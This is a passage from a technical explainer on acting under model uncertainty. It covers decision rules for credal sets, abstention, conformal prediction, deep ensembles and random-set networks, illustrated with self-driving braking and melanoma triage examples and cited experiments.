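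If the evidence is compatible with any probability from 0.01% to 20%, a credal set can represent this range. The expected cost of driving on then lies between 0.1 and 200, and that of braking between 0.8 and 1. The maximin rule selects the action with the best worst case. For costs, and a credal set $\mathcal{C}$, it is

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\,\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{cost}(a)]$$

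The car brakes, because a worst case of about 1 is better than one of 200. (The name comes from the version for benefits, which maximises the minimum.)

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) lists two less pessimistic rules. E-admissibility keeps every action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality discards an action only if some other action is better under all of them. In this example, driving on is best below 0.1% and braking is best above it, so both rules keep both actions. This fairly reflects the uncertainty but leaves the choice between them unresolved.

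One objection to maximin is that it considers only the worst case. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) distinguishes it from minimax regret, which compares each action with the best action available under the same probability and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Both rules recommend braking when the probability ranges from 0.01% to 20%. When it ranges from 0 to 0.15%, the worst-case cost is 1.5 for driving on and 1 for braking, so maximin still recommends braking. But the largest regret is about 0.5 for driving on and 1 for braking, so minimax regret recommends driving on. The choice of rule matters most when the upper limit of the range is close to the threshold.

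A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by probabilities, would reply that the car doesn't need a set at all. It can assign weights to the plausible models and average their predictions. If models with a total weight of 98% give a pedestrian a probability of 0.01%, and models with a weight of 2% give 20%, the average is

$$0.98 \times 0.0001 + 0.02 \times 0.20 \approx 0.0041$$

This probability of 0.41% is four times the threshold, so the car brakes. It would brake even if the models that give a probability of 20% had a total weight of only 0.45%. When the car must choose immediately, it needs only the average probability, because expected cost is linear in $p$.

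Much of the disagreement is therefore about where the weights come from. For familiar objects, a developer can check them against past frequencies. For an unfamiliar object, there may be no such record, yet the car drives on if the weight is 0.1% and brakes if it is 1%. A supporter of credal sets would say that nobody should risk a life on that guess, but the limits of a credal set can be guesses too. If the upper limit were 0.09% instead of 20%, the car would also drive on under maximin.

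Neither averaging the models' outputs nor forming a credal set from them helps if every model makes the same mistake. If five networks all return 0.01%, the average is 0.01% and the credal set has no width.

Disagreement between models matters more when the car or doctor can wait. In the earlier example, four networks gave two photographs the same average melanoma probability of 0.5. All four outputs were 0.5 for the first photograph, but they were split between 0.9 and 0.1 for the second. If the only choices are to remove the mole today or never, the two patients should get the same treatment. If a specialist can look first, the second patient may benefit more, because the disagreement comes from missing knowledge that the specialist may have. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) similarly argues that an analysis of uncertainty should start from the decision and its consequences.

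### The price of false alarms

Caution can make a car brake needlessly, and a developer can estimate how often. If the car brakes needlessly for 1 object in 200 and meets 10 objects per kilometre, it will do so every 20 km on average.

Under the assumptions used so far, 1,000 needless stops are as bad as hitting one pedestrian. The extra braking is then worthwhile only if it prevents at least one collision every 20,000 km, a distance many drivers cover in a year or two. A car that would hit a pedestrian that often without the extra braking should not be on the road, so for any reasonably good car, this much caution would do more harm than good.

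That conclusion depends on treating a collision as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. If it is a million times as bad, the extra braking has to prevent only one collision every 20 million km. But the braking threshold also falls to about one in a million, so many more objects will exceed it. Someone has to choose the ratio, because it can't be learned from a classifier's training data.

Needless braking can also cause injuries, for example when the car behind fails to stop. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe was meant to avoid false alarms, and it shows how a developer who considers them too harmful may also weaken the response to real emergencies.

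A milder action can reduce the cost of a needless response. Suppose that easing off the accelerator costs 0.1 if it is needless and, by slowing the car, lowers the cost of a collision from 1,000 to 200. Easing off then has the lowest expected cost for probabilities between about 0.01% and 0.45%. The car would brake hard only at higher probabilities, and a needless response to a slight doubt would cost a tenth as much as needless hard braking.

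### When to abstain

A model can also abstain and pass the case to someone else. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for doing so. In the simple version set out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a correct prediction costs 0, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs a fixed amount $c$. If the most likely label has probability $p_{\max}$, predicting it has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$. The model should therefore predict when

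$$p_{\max} > 1 - c$$

and abstain otherwise. With two classes and $c = 0.2$, it predicts the first class above 80%, the second class below 20%, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the exact probability is irrelevant once it is above the threshold, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The estimates have to be accurate only near the two cut-offs.

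Chow's simple version treats all wrong predictions alike, which is unsuitable for most medical decisions. Suppose a family doctor uses a model to decide whether to reassure a patient with a mole, remove the mole, or refer the patient to a dermatologist. Using invented costs, a missed melanoma costs 100, an unnecessary removal costs 5 and a referral costs 2 whatever the diagnosis. Assume that the dermatologist is always right. If $p$ is the probability of melanoma, the expected costs are

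$$\text{reassure: } 100p \qquad \text{remove: } 5(1-p) \qquad \text{refer: } 2$$

The doctor should reassure the patient if the probability of cancer is below 2%, remove the mole above 60%, and refer the patient in between. At 10%, the expected cost is 10 for reassurance, 4.5 for removal and 2 for referral. Chow's simple rule with $c = 0.2$ would instead accept the label "nevus", because its probability is 90%.

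The cost of a referral includes the appointment, the patient's worry and the delay for everyone else on the waiting list. If the total is above about 4.8, referral never has the lowest expected cost, however uncertain the case. A clinic with a long waiting list might then do better to remove more moles itself.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that Chow's rule is optimal only if the class probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Such thresholds can correct for errors that appear in the examples used to choose them, but an unfamiliar disease is missing from those examples. If the model gives a rare cancer a 99% probability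 of being a nevus, the doctor reassures the patient and makes no referral. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) found that few researchers had yet begun to study abstention on data that differ from the training data.

### Rare severe errors and identical copies

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so the more dangerous of two models can have the higher accuracy. Suppose a test contains 10,000 objects, 20 of them pedestrians. Model A's only errors are mistaking 100 bags for pedestrians, and model B's only errors are mistaking 10 pedestrians for bags. Model B is more accurate (99.9% versus 99%), but with the costs used above, its errors have a total cost of 10,000, compared with 100 for model A's.

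Ranking the models by average cost instead of accuracy corrects the order. Some researchers want more protection, because many small savings can still offset a rare disaster in the average. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost of the worst cases. Over the worst 1% of objects in this test, this measure is 1 for model A and 100 for model B.

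The similarly named value at risk behaves very differently. It is the level that the loss stays at or below with a chosen probability, such as 99%. With 99%, it is zero for model B, because 99.9% of the objects cause no loss and the ten missed pedestrians fall within the 1% that the measure leaves out. A developer worried about disasters rarer than 1 in 100 should not rely on it.

None of these measures shows whether errors happen together, as they do when many cars or hospitals use identical copies of one model.

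Suppose a new infection reaches 100 hospitals. If each hospital has its own model, and each model independently has a 1% chance of missing the disease, one hospital on average will miss it. The chance that ten or more will miss it is less than 1 in 10 million. If all the hospitals use one model, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that none will miss the disease and a 1% chance that all will. Real systems lie between these two cases, because separately developed models can share shortcuts, and no two hospitals record exactly the same data.

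If the harm from each error adds up, this clustering doesn't change the expected harm. But a region may have enough ambulances or intensive care beds for late cases from one hospital and not from a hundred. A second opinion from another hospital in the network also helps little if that hospital runs the same model on the same record.

The same problem affects a fleet of cars whose shared software gives a new kind of object a 0.01% probability of being a pedestrian when the true figure is 20%. Ordinary estimation errors partly cancel out over many different objects, but this one recurs whenever a car encounters that kind of object, until someone notices the error and changes the software. Because the cars share software, a single update can then correct all of them.

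### Acting on a prediction set

A prediction set gives a decision-maker several possible labels, chosen so that the set contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. Hullman and colleagues point out that the set doesn't show how credible each label is. If the set is "bag or pedestrian", the probability of a pedestrian could be 3% or 40%, so the decision-maker needs a further rule for choosing what to do.

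Kiyani and colleagues proved that choosing the action with the best worst case among the labels in a prediction set is optimal for people who want to optimise their value at risk. That measure ignores how bad the outcomes beyond its threshold are, and so does the rule. If a 95% set contains only "bag" and "cardboard box", the car drives on because doing so is harmless for either label. But the true label may lie outside the set in 5% of cases, and some of those objects may be pedestrians.

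Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add a charge for this possibility. Let $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ be the highest cost of action $a$ for any label in the set, $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ the highest cost for any label outside it, and $\alpha$ the permitted error rate. The worst expected cost compatible with the set is

$$L(a) = \ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha \max\bigl(\ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a),\, 0\bigr)$$

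For the bag or box, this gives $0 + 0.05 \times 1000 = 50$ for driving on and 1 for braking, so the car brakes. With these numbers and a 5% error rate, it would brake for every object, whatever the set contained. It could drive past something only if the error rate were below 0.1%. A 95% guarantee is therefore far too weak for a decision in which one outcome is a thousand times worse than another.

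Wang and Dobriban tested their method on chest X-rays labelled as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity (a cloudy area in the lung). The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. The first set of penalties, taken from Kiyani and colleagues, included 10 for doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia, 8 for giving a healthy patient antibiotics, and 6 for additional testing of a healthy patient or 3 for one with pneumonia. The second set multiplied the penalties for severe mistakes by ten and left those for testing unchanged.

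This changes when testing is worthwhile. For a patient who is either healthy or has pneumonia, testing never has the lowest expected cost under the first set of costs. Under the second, it does when the probability of pneumonia is between about 6% and 40%.

Wang and Dobriban compared their method of choosing an action with that of Kiyani and colleagues and with the expected-cost rule applied to calibrated probabilities. They also counted critical mistakes, in which the chosen action was the worst possible one for the patient's true condition. Under the first set of costs, the expected-cost rule had the lowest average cost but made many more critical mistakes. Wang and Dobriban's method made fewer than that of Kiyani and colleagues, at a slightly higher average cost. Under the second set, Wang and Dobriban's method almost eliminated critical mistakes, and its average cost was nearly as low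 as that of the expected-cost rule. The average cost of Kiyani and colleagues' method increased greatly as the permitted error rate rose.

These results partly support the Bayesian reply. The expected-cost rule did what it was designed to do, and someone who finds its critical mistakes unacceptable may have assigned those mistakes too low a cost. But the researchers split one collection of X-rays at random into training, calibration and test images, so the test images were familiar. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a new disease or scanner.

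A second experiment used photographs from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. A standard object detector estimated whether a person or vehicle was close ahead and whether a vehicle was close on the left or right. The program then chose whether to stop, move left, move right or keep going. The penalty was 60 for a collision, 6 for stopping on a clear road and 2 for stopping for a real obstacle. Moving sideways had a penalty of 3, or 5 if nothing was ahead.

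Wang and Dobriban's method matched or beat the alternatives on average cost and on the guaranteed worst case. It also made fewer collision choices than Kiyani and colleagues' method in every type of hazardous scene. The average cost of Kiyani and colleagues' method began to rise once the permitted error rate exceeded about 3%, which fits the argument that ignoring labels outside the set becomes harmful.

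Wang and Dobriban call this a toy experiment, and it did not involve driving a car. The program estimated how close objects were from their size and position in single photographs, without information about movement. The costs were also mild for a driving problem. If the only options are to stop or keep going, a car following the expected-cost rule keeps going until the probability of an obstacle reaches about 9%, compared with 0.1% in the earlier example. The experiment is evidence about how to turn sets into actions, but not about how safely a car would drive with them.

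### Acting on a credal set

Löhr and colleagues tested what happens when dangerous cases are scarce in the training data. They simulated patients who were healthy, had flu or had sepsis, with the following costs:

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

The training data included only about 6 of 120 septic patients with unusual symptoms. Almost all the training patients with unusual symptoms were healthy, so an ordinary model learned to send people with those symptoms home.

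The new method builds a credal set that widens when a patient resembles few training examples, then chooses the action that limits the cost of the worst cases. Compared with an ordinary model with the expected-cost rule, it cut the average cost of the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7. The extra caution raised the average cost over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97, or about 21%.

How the set was built made a large difference. Applying the same cautious rule to the ordinary model's single prediction, or to credal sets from an ensemble, also lowered the cost of the worst cases, but the average cost was about three times as high because nearly every patient went to intensive care. With 30 of the unusual sepsis patients in the training data instead of 6, the ensemble's sets did about as well as the new ones (6.36 versus 6.49 for the worst cases), and the ordinary model improved to 7.4. Good credal sets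 are therefore most useful while data are scarce.

Part of the danger in this simulation comes from the cost table. If a patient is either healthy or septic, the expected-cost rule sends them home even with a 30% probability of sepsis, because the table makes a missed case only 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary stay in intensive care. If a missed case cost 1,000, the rule would stop sending patients home at a sepsis probability of about 0.6%. More realistic costs would prevent some of the errors without a credal set. They would help less with the unusual patients, because the model may give them a very low probability of sepsis.

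The researchers' simulated driving task isolates this second problem. A car on a grid can take a short route through three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a long detour without hazards. The short route ends in a crash on about 27% of drives but earns more points on average than the detour (20.4 versus 14). The car plans its route from a fixed record of past visits to each square.

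A planner that maximised the average score usually took the short route. A second planner tried to avoid the worst outcomes but relied on the crash rate in the record. While the record contained no crashes, it estimated the risk as zero and drove into the hazard too. No penalty for crashing could have changed this, because any penalty multiplied by zero is zero. The planner with a credal set allowed for a crash probability as high as 85% after one visit without a crash, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. It always took the detour and never crashed, but gave up about a third of the points it could have earned on average.

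The average-maximising planner's behaviour again depends on the scoring, which deducted only 8 points for a crash and awarded 40 for reaching the goal. If the penalty were about 32 points or more, the detour would have the better average score, and a planner using the true crash rate would take it without any added aversion to risk.

The cautious planner also needed a lot of data about the safe route. Even with 1,000 crash-free visits to every ordinary square on record, the worst-case probability of a crash somewhere along the detour was 4.6%. Löhr and colleagues note that with too few visits to those squares, the planner would no longer choose the detour. A real car that applied a worst-case rule would also need extensive data about ordinary roads, or it would classify every route as too dangerous.

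## Outputs that express doubt: ensembles, prediction sets and sets of probabilities

A planner or a doctor can respond to a model's uncertainty only if the model outputs some measure of it. Some methods measure it by comparing the predictions of many networks, and others by checking how close an input is to the training examples. A model can also return several labels instead of one, or a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Each method has drawbacks and relies on an assumption that may not hold for an unfamiliar input.

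### Averaging over many sets of weights

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many others would have fitted the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network takes all of them into account. The developer first chooses a prior $p(\omega)$, which is a probability distribution over the possible weights $\omega$ before any training. Kendall and Gal give a bell curve centred on zero as an example. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to give the posterior $p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})$, which favours weights that fit the data well. The prediction for an input $x$ is an average over all possible weights:

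$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\omega$$

Weights that fit the training data badly contribute almost nothing to this average. If the weights that fit well give different predictions for $x$, the spread of those predictions measures epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a modern network, because Bayes' rule requires the overall probability of the training data, which is an integral over every combination of millions of weights. Practical methods instead average over a small number of networks. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* credits two early studies with starting much of this work, one on Monte Carlo dropout and one on ensembles.

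The repeated runs behind Kendall and Gal's variance formula, given earlier, are an example of Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during prediction and averages the softmax outputs of $T$ runs to approximate the integral. Training takes about as much computation as for an ordinary network, but each prediction takes $T$ runs instead of one, which matters in a car that has to label dozens of objects several times a second.

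The method assumes that randomly switching off units approximates drawing weights from the posterior reasonably well. The mathematical argument for this is that training with dropout finds the closest match to the posterior within a simple family of distributions, in which each weight is either near a learned value or near zero. However, even the closest match in that family can be poor. All the runs also start from the same learned weights, so they may share mistakes that a separately trained network would not make.

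### Deep ensembles and the entropy split

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Each network receives the same input, and the program averages their softmax outputs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* that some researchers regard this as an approximation to the Bayesian average. The approximation is rough because every network counts equally, however well it fits the data.

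Suppose five ensemble members classify a photograph of a mole. The entropy in the table is a standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, in units called nats. For two labels, it ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to 0.69, when each label has half.

| Member | Probability of melanoma | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
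| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Average of the column | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The average prediction, 0.33, has an entropy of 0.64. This is the total uncertainty, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* splits it as follows:

$$\underbrace{H\bigl(\bar{p}\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

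Here $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average of all $M$ predictions. The remainder $I$, called the mutual information, measures how much the members disagree. In the example, the members' average entropy is 0.32, so disagreement accounts for about 0.31 of the total.

If all five members had returned 0.33, the average prediction and its entropy would not have changed. But each member's entropy would also have been 0.64, so the difference between the entropy of the average and the members' average entropy, which measures disagreement, would have been zero.

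The size of the epistemic share depends on the formula. For the five members in the table, disagreement is 49% of the total entropy, but 56% of the total under Kendall and Gal's variance formula. Hofman and colleagues cite research showing that the entropy split lacks several properties expected of such a measure, and their software includes alternatives based on variance and distance.

The aleatoric term is also meaningful only for familiar inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* shows this with five networks trained on a simple problem. A single network's entropy was reliably high for ambiguous inputs of a familiar kind but could be high or low for unfamiliar inputs. The five networks disagreed strongly only on the unfamiliar inputs. If the photograph of the mole shows an unfamiliar disease, the value of 0.32 is therefore a poor measure of how ambiguous the picture is.

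The main drawback of ensembles is that they need more computing time and memory than a single network. When Hofman and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a single network took about 3 hours to train and an ensemble of ten took about 25. The computer must also store all ten networks and run each of them for every prediction.

Some variants of ensembles use fewer computing resources because their members share parts of the network. A sub-ensemble has one common trunk and duplicates only some of the layers, while Masksembles runs one network with a fixed set of overlapping masks that each switch off different units. Sharing can also remove the disagreement that the method is meant to measure. In the same comparison, a sub-ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 was no better than chance at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, although a single ordinary network did this fairly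 well.

Large networks may lose this disagreement even when they are built without shared parts. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2025 paper by Kirsch, who found that an ensemble of large models can behave like one with far fewer members. Ensembles rely on their members disagreeing where the training data give no guidance, so $I$ does not reveal mistakes that all the members share.

### Measuring familiarity in one pass

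The deterministic methods mentioned earlier need only one run of one network. They use its features, the list of numbers into which it has converted an image just before the last layer. The method in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, DDU for short, works like this:

1. Train a classifier with a restriction on its layers (explained below).
2. Compute the features of every training image, and fit a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class.
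3. For a new image, compute the features $z$ and the density of the training data at that point, $q(z) = \sum_k q(y{=}k)\, q(z \mid y{=}k)$.

The result is a label, a softmax distribution and a density. A low density means few training images had similar features. Fitting the curves takes one extra pass over the training images, and each prediction takes little more computation than it would with an ordinary network.

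DDU's developers tested it on networks trained on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and then gave the networks pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, but it took almost any value for the clothing. Density separated the clothing from the digits, but not the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. A clinic would therefore need both scores. It might take a better photograph if entropy and density were both high, and refer the case to a specialist if density were low.

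In that test, density separated clothing from digits only for the network with the restriction on its layers. For two older designs without it, the densities overlapped. The cause is feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. A classifier needs only the features that separate its own classes. If the outline of a lesion is enough to tell melanoma from nevus, the network may discard the texture. A seborrheic keratosis with a round outline then has the same features as a nevus, so its density is high.

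The restriction is meant to keep different inputs apart. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the distance $d_F$ between their features should stay within fixed multiples of the distance $d_I$ between the inputs themselves:

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d_F\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2)\bigr) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper one prevents a tiny change in the picture from moving the features far. Developers use spectral normalisation, which caps how far each layer can stretch distances, to help keep a network within both limits. It works best in residual networks, where a block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If the correction changes by at most half the distance between two inputs, the outputs are still at least half as far apart as the inputs.

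That guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten such blocks, the lower limit is $0.5^{10}$, about a thousandth of the original distance. Developers also often set the cap too high for the argument to apply. The argument needs the correction to stretch distances by a factor of less than 1, but Hofman and colleagues used a cap of 6 for one such method. Developers therefore need to test each network for feature collapse. The restriction also concerns distances between images, so it may not separate a rare cancer from an ordinary mole that looks very much like it.

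Two older methods use distance in the network's last layer to estimate uncertainty. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) uses a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns a centre for each class and measures a new image's distance from the nearest centre. An image halfway between melanoma and nevus is far from both centres, so DUQ can give an ambiguous mole the same score as an unfamiliar disease. Both methods require more changes to training than DDU does.

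### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any classifier into a prediction set with a guaranteed average error rate. The developer supplies a trained classifier, an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and $n$ labelled calibration cases that played no part in training. A common version has three steps:

1. For each calibration case, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
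2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new case, keep every label whose probability is at least 1 minus the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If that score is 0.85, the program keeps every label with a probability of at least $1 - 0.85 = 0.15$. If a new lesion has probabilities of 0.70 for nevus, 0.20 for melanoma and 0.10 for keratosis, the prediction set is {nevus, melanoma}.

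The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Adding the new case's score to the 99 calibration scores makes 100. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, the correct label is in the set. The argument does not require an accurate or well-calibrated classifier, but a bad one produces larger sets.

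It does require exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 cases would not change how probable they are. Patients at one clinic roughly satisfy this condition if the camera and the mix of diseases stay the same.

The guarantee is cheap, since the developer only has to sort a list of scores, but it is easy to misread. It covers the average over all patients, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Suppose 95% of a clinic's patients have a nevus and 5% have melanoma. If the sets contain the correct label for 94% of the nevi and only 14% of the melanomas, overall coverage is

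$$0.95 \times 0.94 + 0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.90$$

The guarantee holds, yet 86% of the melanoma patients receive a set without melanoma in it.

Hofman and colleagues measured a similar gap on microscope images of mouse bone. They estimated the probability of each of the three classes from about 15 expert labels per image. With the version of conformal prediction described above, the sets contained the correct label 90% of the time, as guaranteed. But only 74% of the images had sets whose labels together accounted for at least 90% of the expert votes. Another scoring rule raised this share to 79% and increased the average set size from 1.46 to 1.82 labels.

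A developer can protect melanoma patients by computing a separate threshold from melanoma cases alone, if there are enough of them. An error rate of 10% needs at least 9 cases. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and the set must include every label. An error rate of 0.1%, the level at which the car in the earlier example could begin to drive past anything, needs at least 999 cases, and a hospital may not have that many examples of a rare cancer.

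The guaranteed 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. A hospital that calibrates on 99 cases and keeps the same threshold for years may have a true coverage several points above or below 90%, just because of which patients were in the set.

Distribution shift breaks the counting argument. If the hospital buys a new camera and 30% of the new images have scores above 0.85, coverage drops to 70%, and the output doesn't show the change. Suppose a patient has a cancer that the classifier has no label for, so no threshold could put it in the prediction set. If the classifier returns 0.97 for nevus, 0.02 for melanoma and 0.01 for keratosis, the set is {nevus}, the same as for an easy, correctly labelled mole. A doctor might trust this set more than a bare label because it comes with a guarantee.

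A large prediction set doesn't show why the classifier is unsure. Hofman and colleagues point out that conformal prediction does not clearly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A classifier might output {nevus, melanoma} because the photograph is blurred or because the training data contained few lesions of this type.

### Lower and upper probabilities

In a credal set, each label has a lower and an upper probability. The simplest way to build such a set starts from an ensemble. The credal wrapper takes the smallest and largest probability that any member gives to each label:

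$$\underline{p}_k = \min_m p_{k,m}, \qquad \overline{p}_k = \max_m p_{k,m}$$

For the five networks that examined the mole, melanoma has a lower probability of 0.02 and an upper probability of 0.90, and nevus has 0.10 and 0.98. The limits for nevus follow from those for melanoma because, as *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) states, the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. The credal set consists of all distributions within these limits.

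A credal set doesn't require weighting the members, but it discards information. If the three middle members had all returned 0.46 instead of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, the interval would still be 0.02 to 0.90, but the disagreement term in the entropy split would fall from 0.31 to 0.19. A single badly trained member can widen the interval, and adding members can never narrow it.

If a program needs one probability from the set, the credal wrapper computes a value between the limits. With two labels, this is the midpoint, so the mole gets a melanoma probability of 0.46, compared with 0.33 from the ordinary average of the same networks' outputs.

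Other methods train networks to produce the limits directly. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes credal deep ensembles, in which every member outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class. Their training uses ideas from distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for the worst of several plausible data distributions, not just the average of the training data. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, these ensembles detected unfamiliar inputs better than standard ones and performed about as well on familiar data. A developer still has to train several networks.

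### Random-set networks

A random-set network assigns probability to groups of labels as well as to single ones. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a die whose 1 and 2 faces are covered. If a covered face comes up, an observer learns only that the result was 1 or 2. The probability of that observation belongs to the set {1, 2}, because the observation doesn't show how to divide it between the two faces.

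The amount that the network assigns to a set $A$ is its mass, $m(A)$, and all the masses add up to 1. Suppose a network gives a lesion a mass of 0.5 for {nevus}, 0.1 for {keratosis} and 0.4 for {nevus, melanoma}. The belief in $A$ is the total mass of all sets that lie entirely inside $A$, and its plausibility is the total mass of all sets that overlap with it. Any probability $P$ in the corresponding credal set satisfies

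$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) \le P(A) \le \mathrm{Pl}(A)$$

To get a single number for each label, the program divides each set's mass equally among the labels in it. The result for each label is called its pignistic probability, from the Latin word for a wager.

| Label | Belief | Pignistic probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Melanoma | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Keratosis | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

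The middle column is the same as the classifier output in the conformal example. An ordinary network that returned 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would not show that the probability of melanoma could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

The network learns beliefs from ordinary labelled images. For each training image, the target belief is 1 for every set that contains the correct label and 0 for every other set. A task with 100 labels has about $10^{30}$ subsets, which is too many to use, so Manchingal and colleagues keep all the single labels and add a limited number of larger sets. To choose these, they run the training images through an existing network and pick the sets of classes whose features overlap most. In one series of tests on a task with ten labels, they used 20 of the 1,013 possible sets of two or more labels.

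Each prediction requires only one run of one network, so it takes far less computation than a prediction from an ensemble. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same kind of output to networks that classify the points of a graph, such as the members of a social network.

Manchingal and colleagues report that their random-set networks were more accurate than Bayesian networks and ensembles, and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, on several image collections, including ImageNet. They also altered images of handwritten digits to deceive the networks. An ordinary network misclassified two altered images with 99.0% and 96.7% confidence, while the random-set network's confidence was 32.6% and 48.3%. The developers ran these comparisons themselves and trained all the competing models from scratch, which is fair to each method but differs from the common practice of starting from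 a pretrained network.

The training targets give a further reason to doubt how the network handles unfamiliar inputs. Every target is fully certain, so a network that matched them all perfectly would assign all its mass to single labels, and its credal sets would have no width. Wide sets arise where the network cannot separate overlapping classes, but it is not trained to produce one for a picture unlike any it has received. The output also has no place for "none of these", because all the mass goes to sets of listed labels. For an unlisted disease, the network can at most assign its mass to the full list.

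### Do credal sets improve on ensembles?

When the two methods use different networks, a better result may come from better networks rather than from the method itself. Hofman and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the credal wrapper to the same ten trained networks as their deep ensemble. The AUC here measures how well the uncertainty scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The last row gives accuracy on the images left after abstention, averaged over all abstention rates.

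| | Deep ensemble | Credal wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar unfamiliar images (AUC) | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10, very different images (AUC) | 0.928 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet, similar unfamiliar images (AUC) | 0.783 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet, very different images (AUC) | 0.820 | 0.828 |
| ImageNet, accuracy with abstention | 0.935 | 0.930 |

The credal wrapper was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images in all four tests and slightly worse at identifying when to abstain on familiar ones. It needed no further training, so someone who already has an ensemble can get the better detection with little extra effort. The comparison did not include random-set networks.

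The improvement may not come from the sets themselves, because the methods also used different formulas to turn their outputs into an uncertainty score. The choice of formula can matter a great deal. For example, one lesion might have a melanoma probability between 0.40 and 0.60, and another between 0.02 and 0.20. The first is slightly more uncertain by the width of the interval (0.20 versus 0.18), but the second is far more uncertain by another common measure, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set (0.02 versus 0.40).

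Wang and colleagues tested this directly by representing the predictions of six kinds of models in two ways, as an average with a spread and as a credal set. They scored both representations with three measures on 14 benchmarks, repeating each configuration ten times. Neither representation was better on all three measures, and the two differed more clearly in detecting unfamiliar inputs than in abstention. This is good evidence against the claim that sets are generally superior, though particular combinations of set and measure may still work well.

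The limits of a credal set may also be wrong. Hofman and colleagues checked how often the sets contained the distribution of expert votes for an image. On the pictures of mouse bone, credal sets from three ensemble methods contained it for fewer than 5% of the images. On a small collection of MRI scans, one method reached 83%, but only by producing very wide intervals, and the other two stayed below 30%. The votes of 15 people are a noisy estimate, which explains part of the failure. Still, a planner that treats an upper probability of 0.4 as the true maximum would be relying on a limit that isn't guaranteed.

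Conformal prediction can supply such a guarantee. One method in the *probly* software measures how far a classifier's predictions are from experts' votes on calibration images, then builds a credal set of the corresponding size around each new prediction. It needs several expert labels for every calibration image, and it again assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

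### Cheaper credal sets and language models

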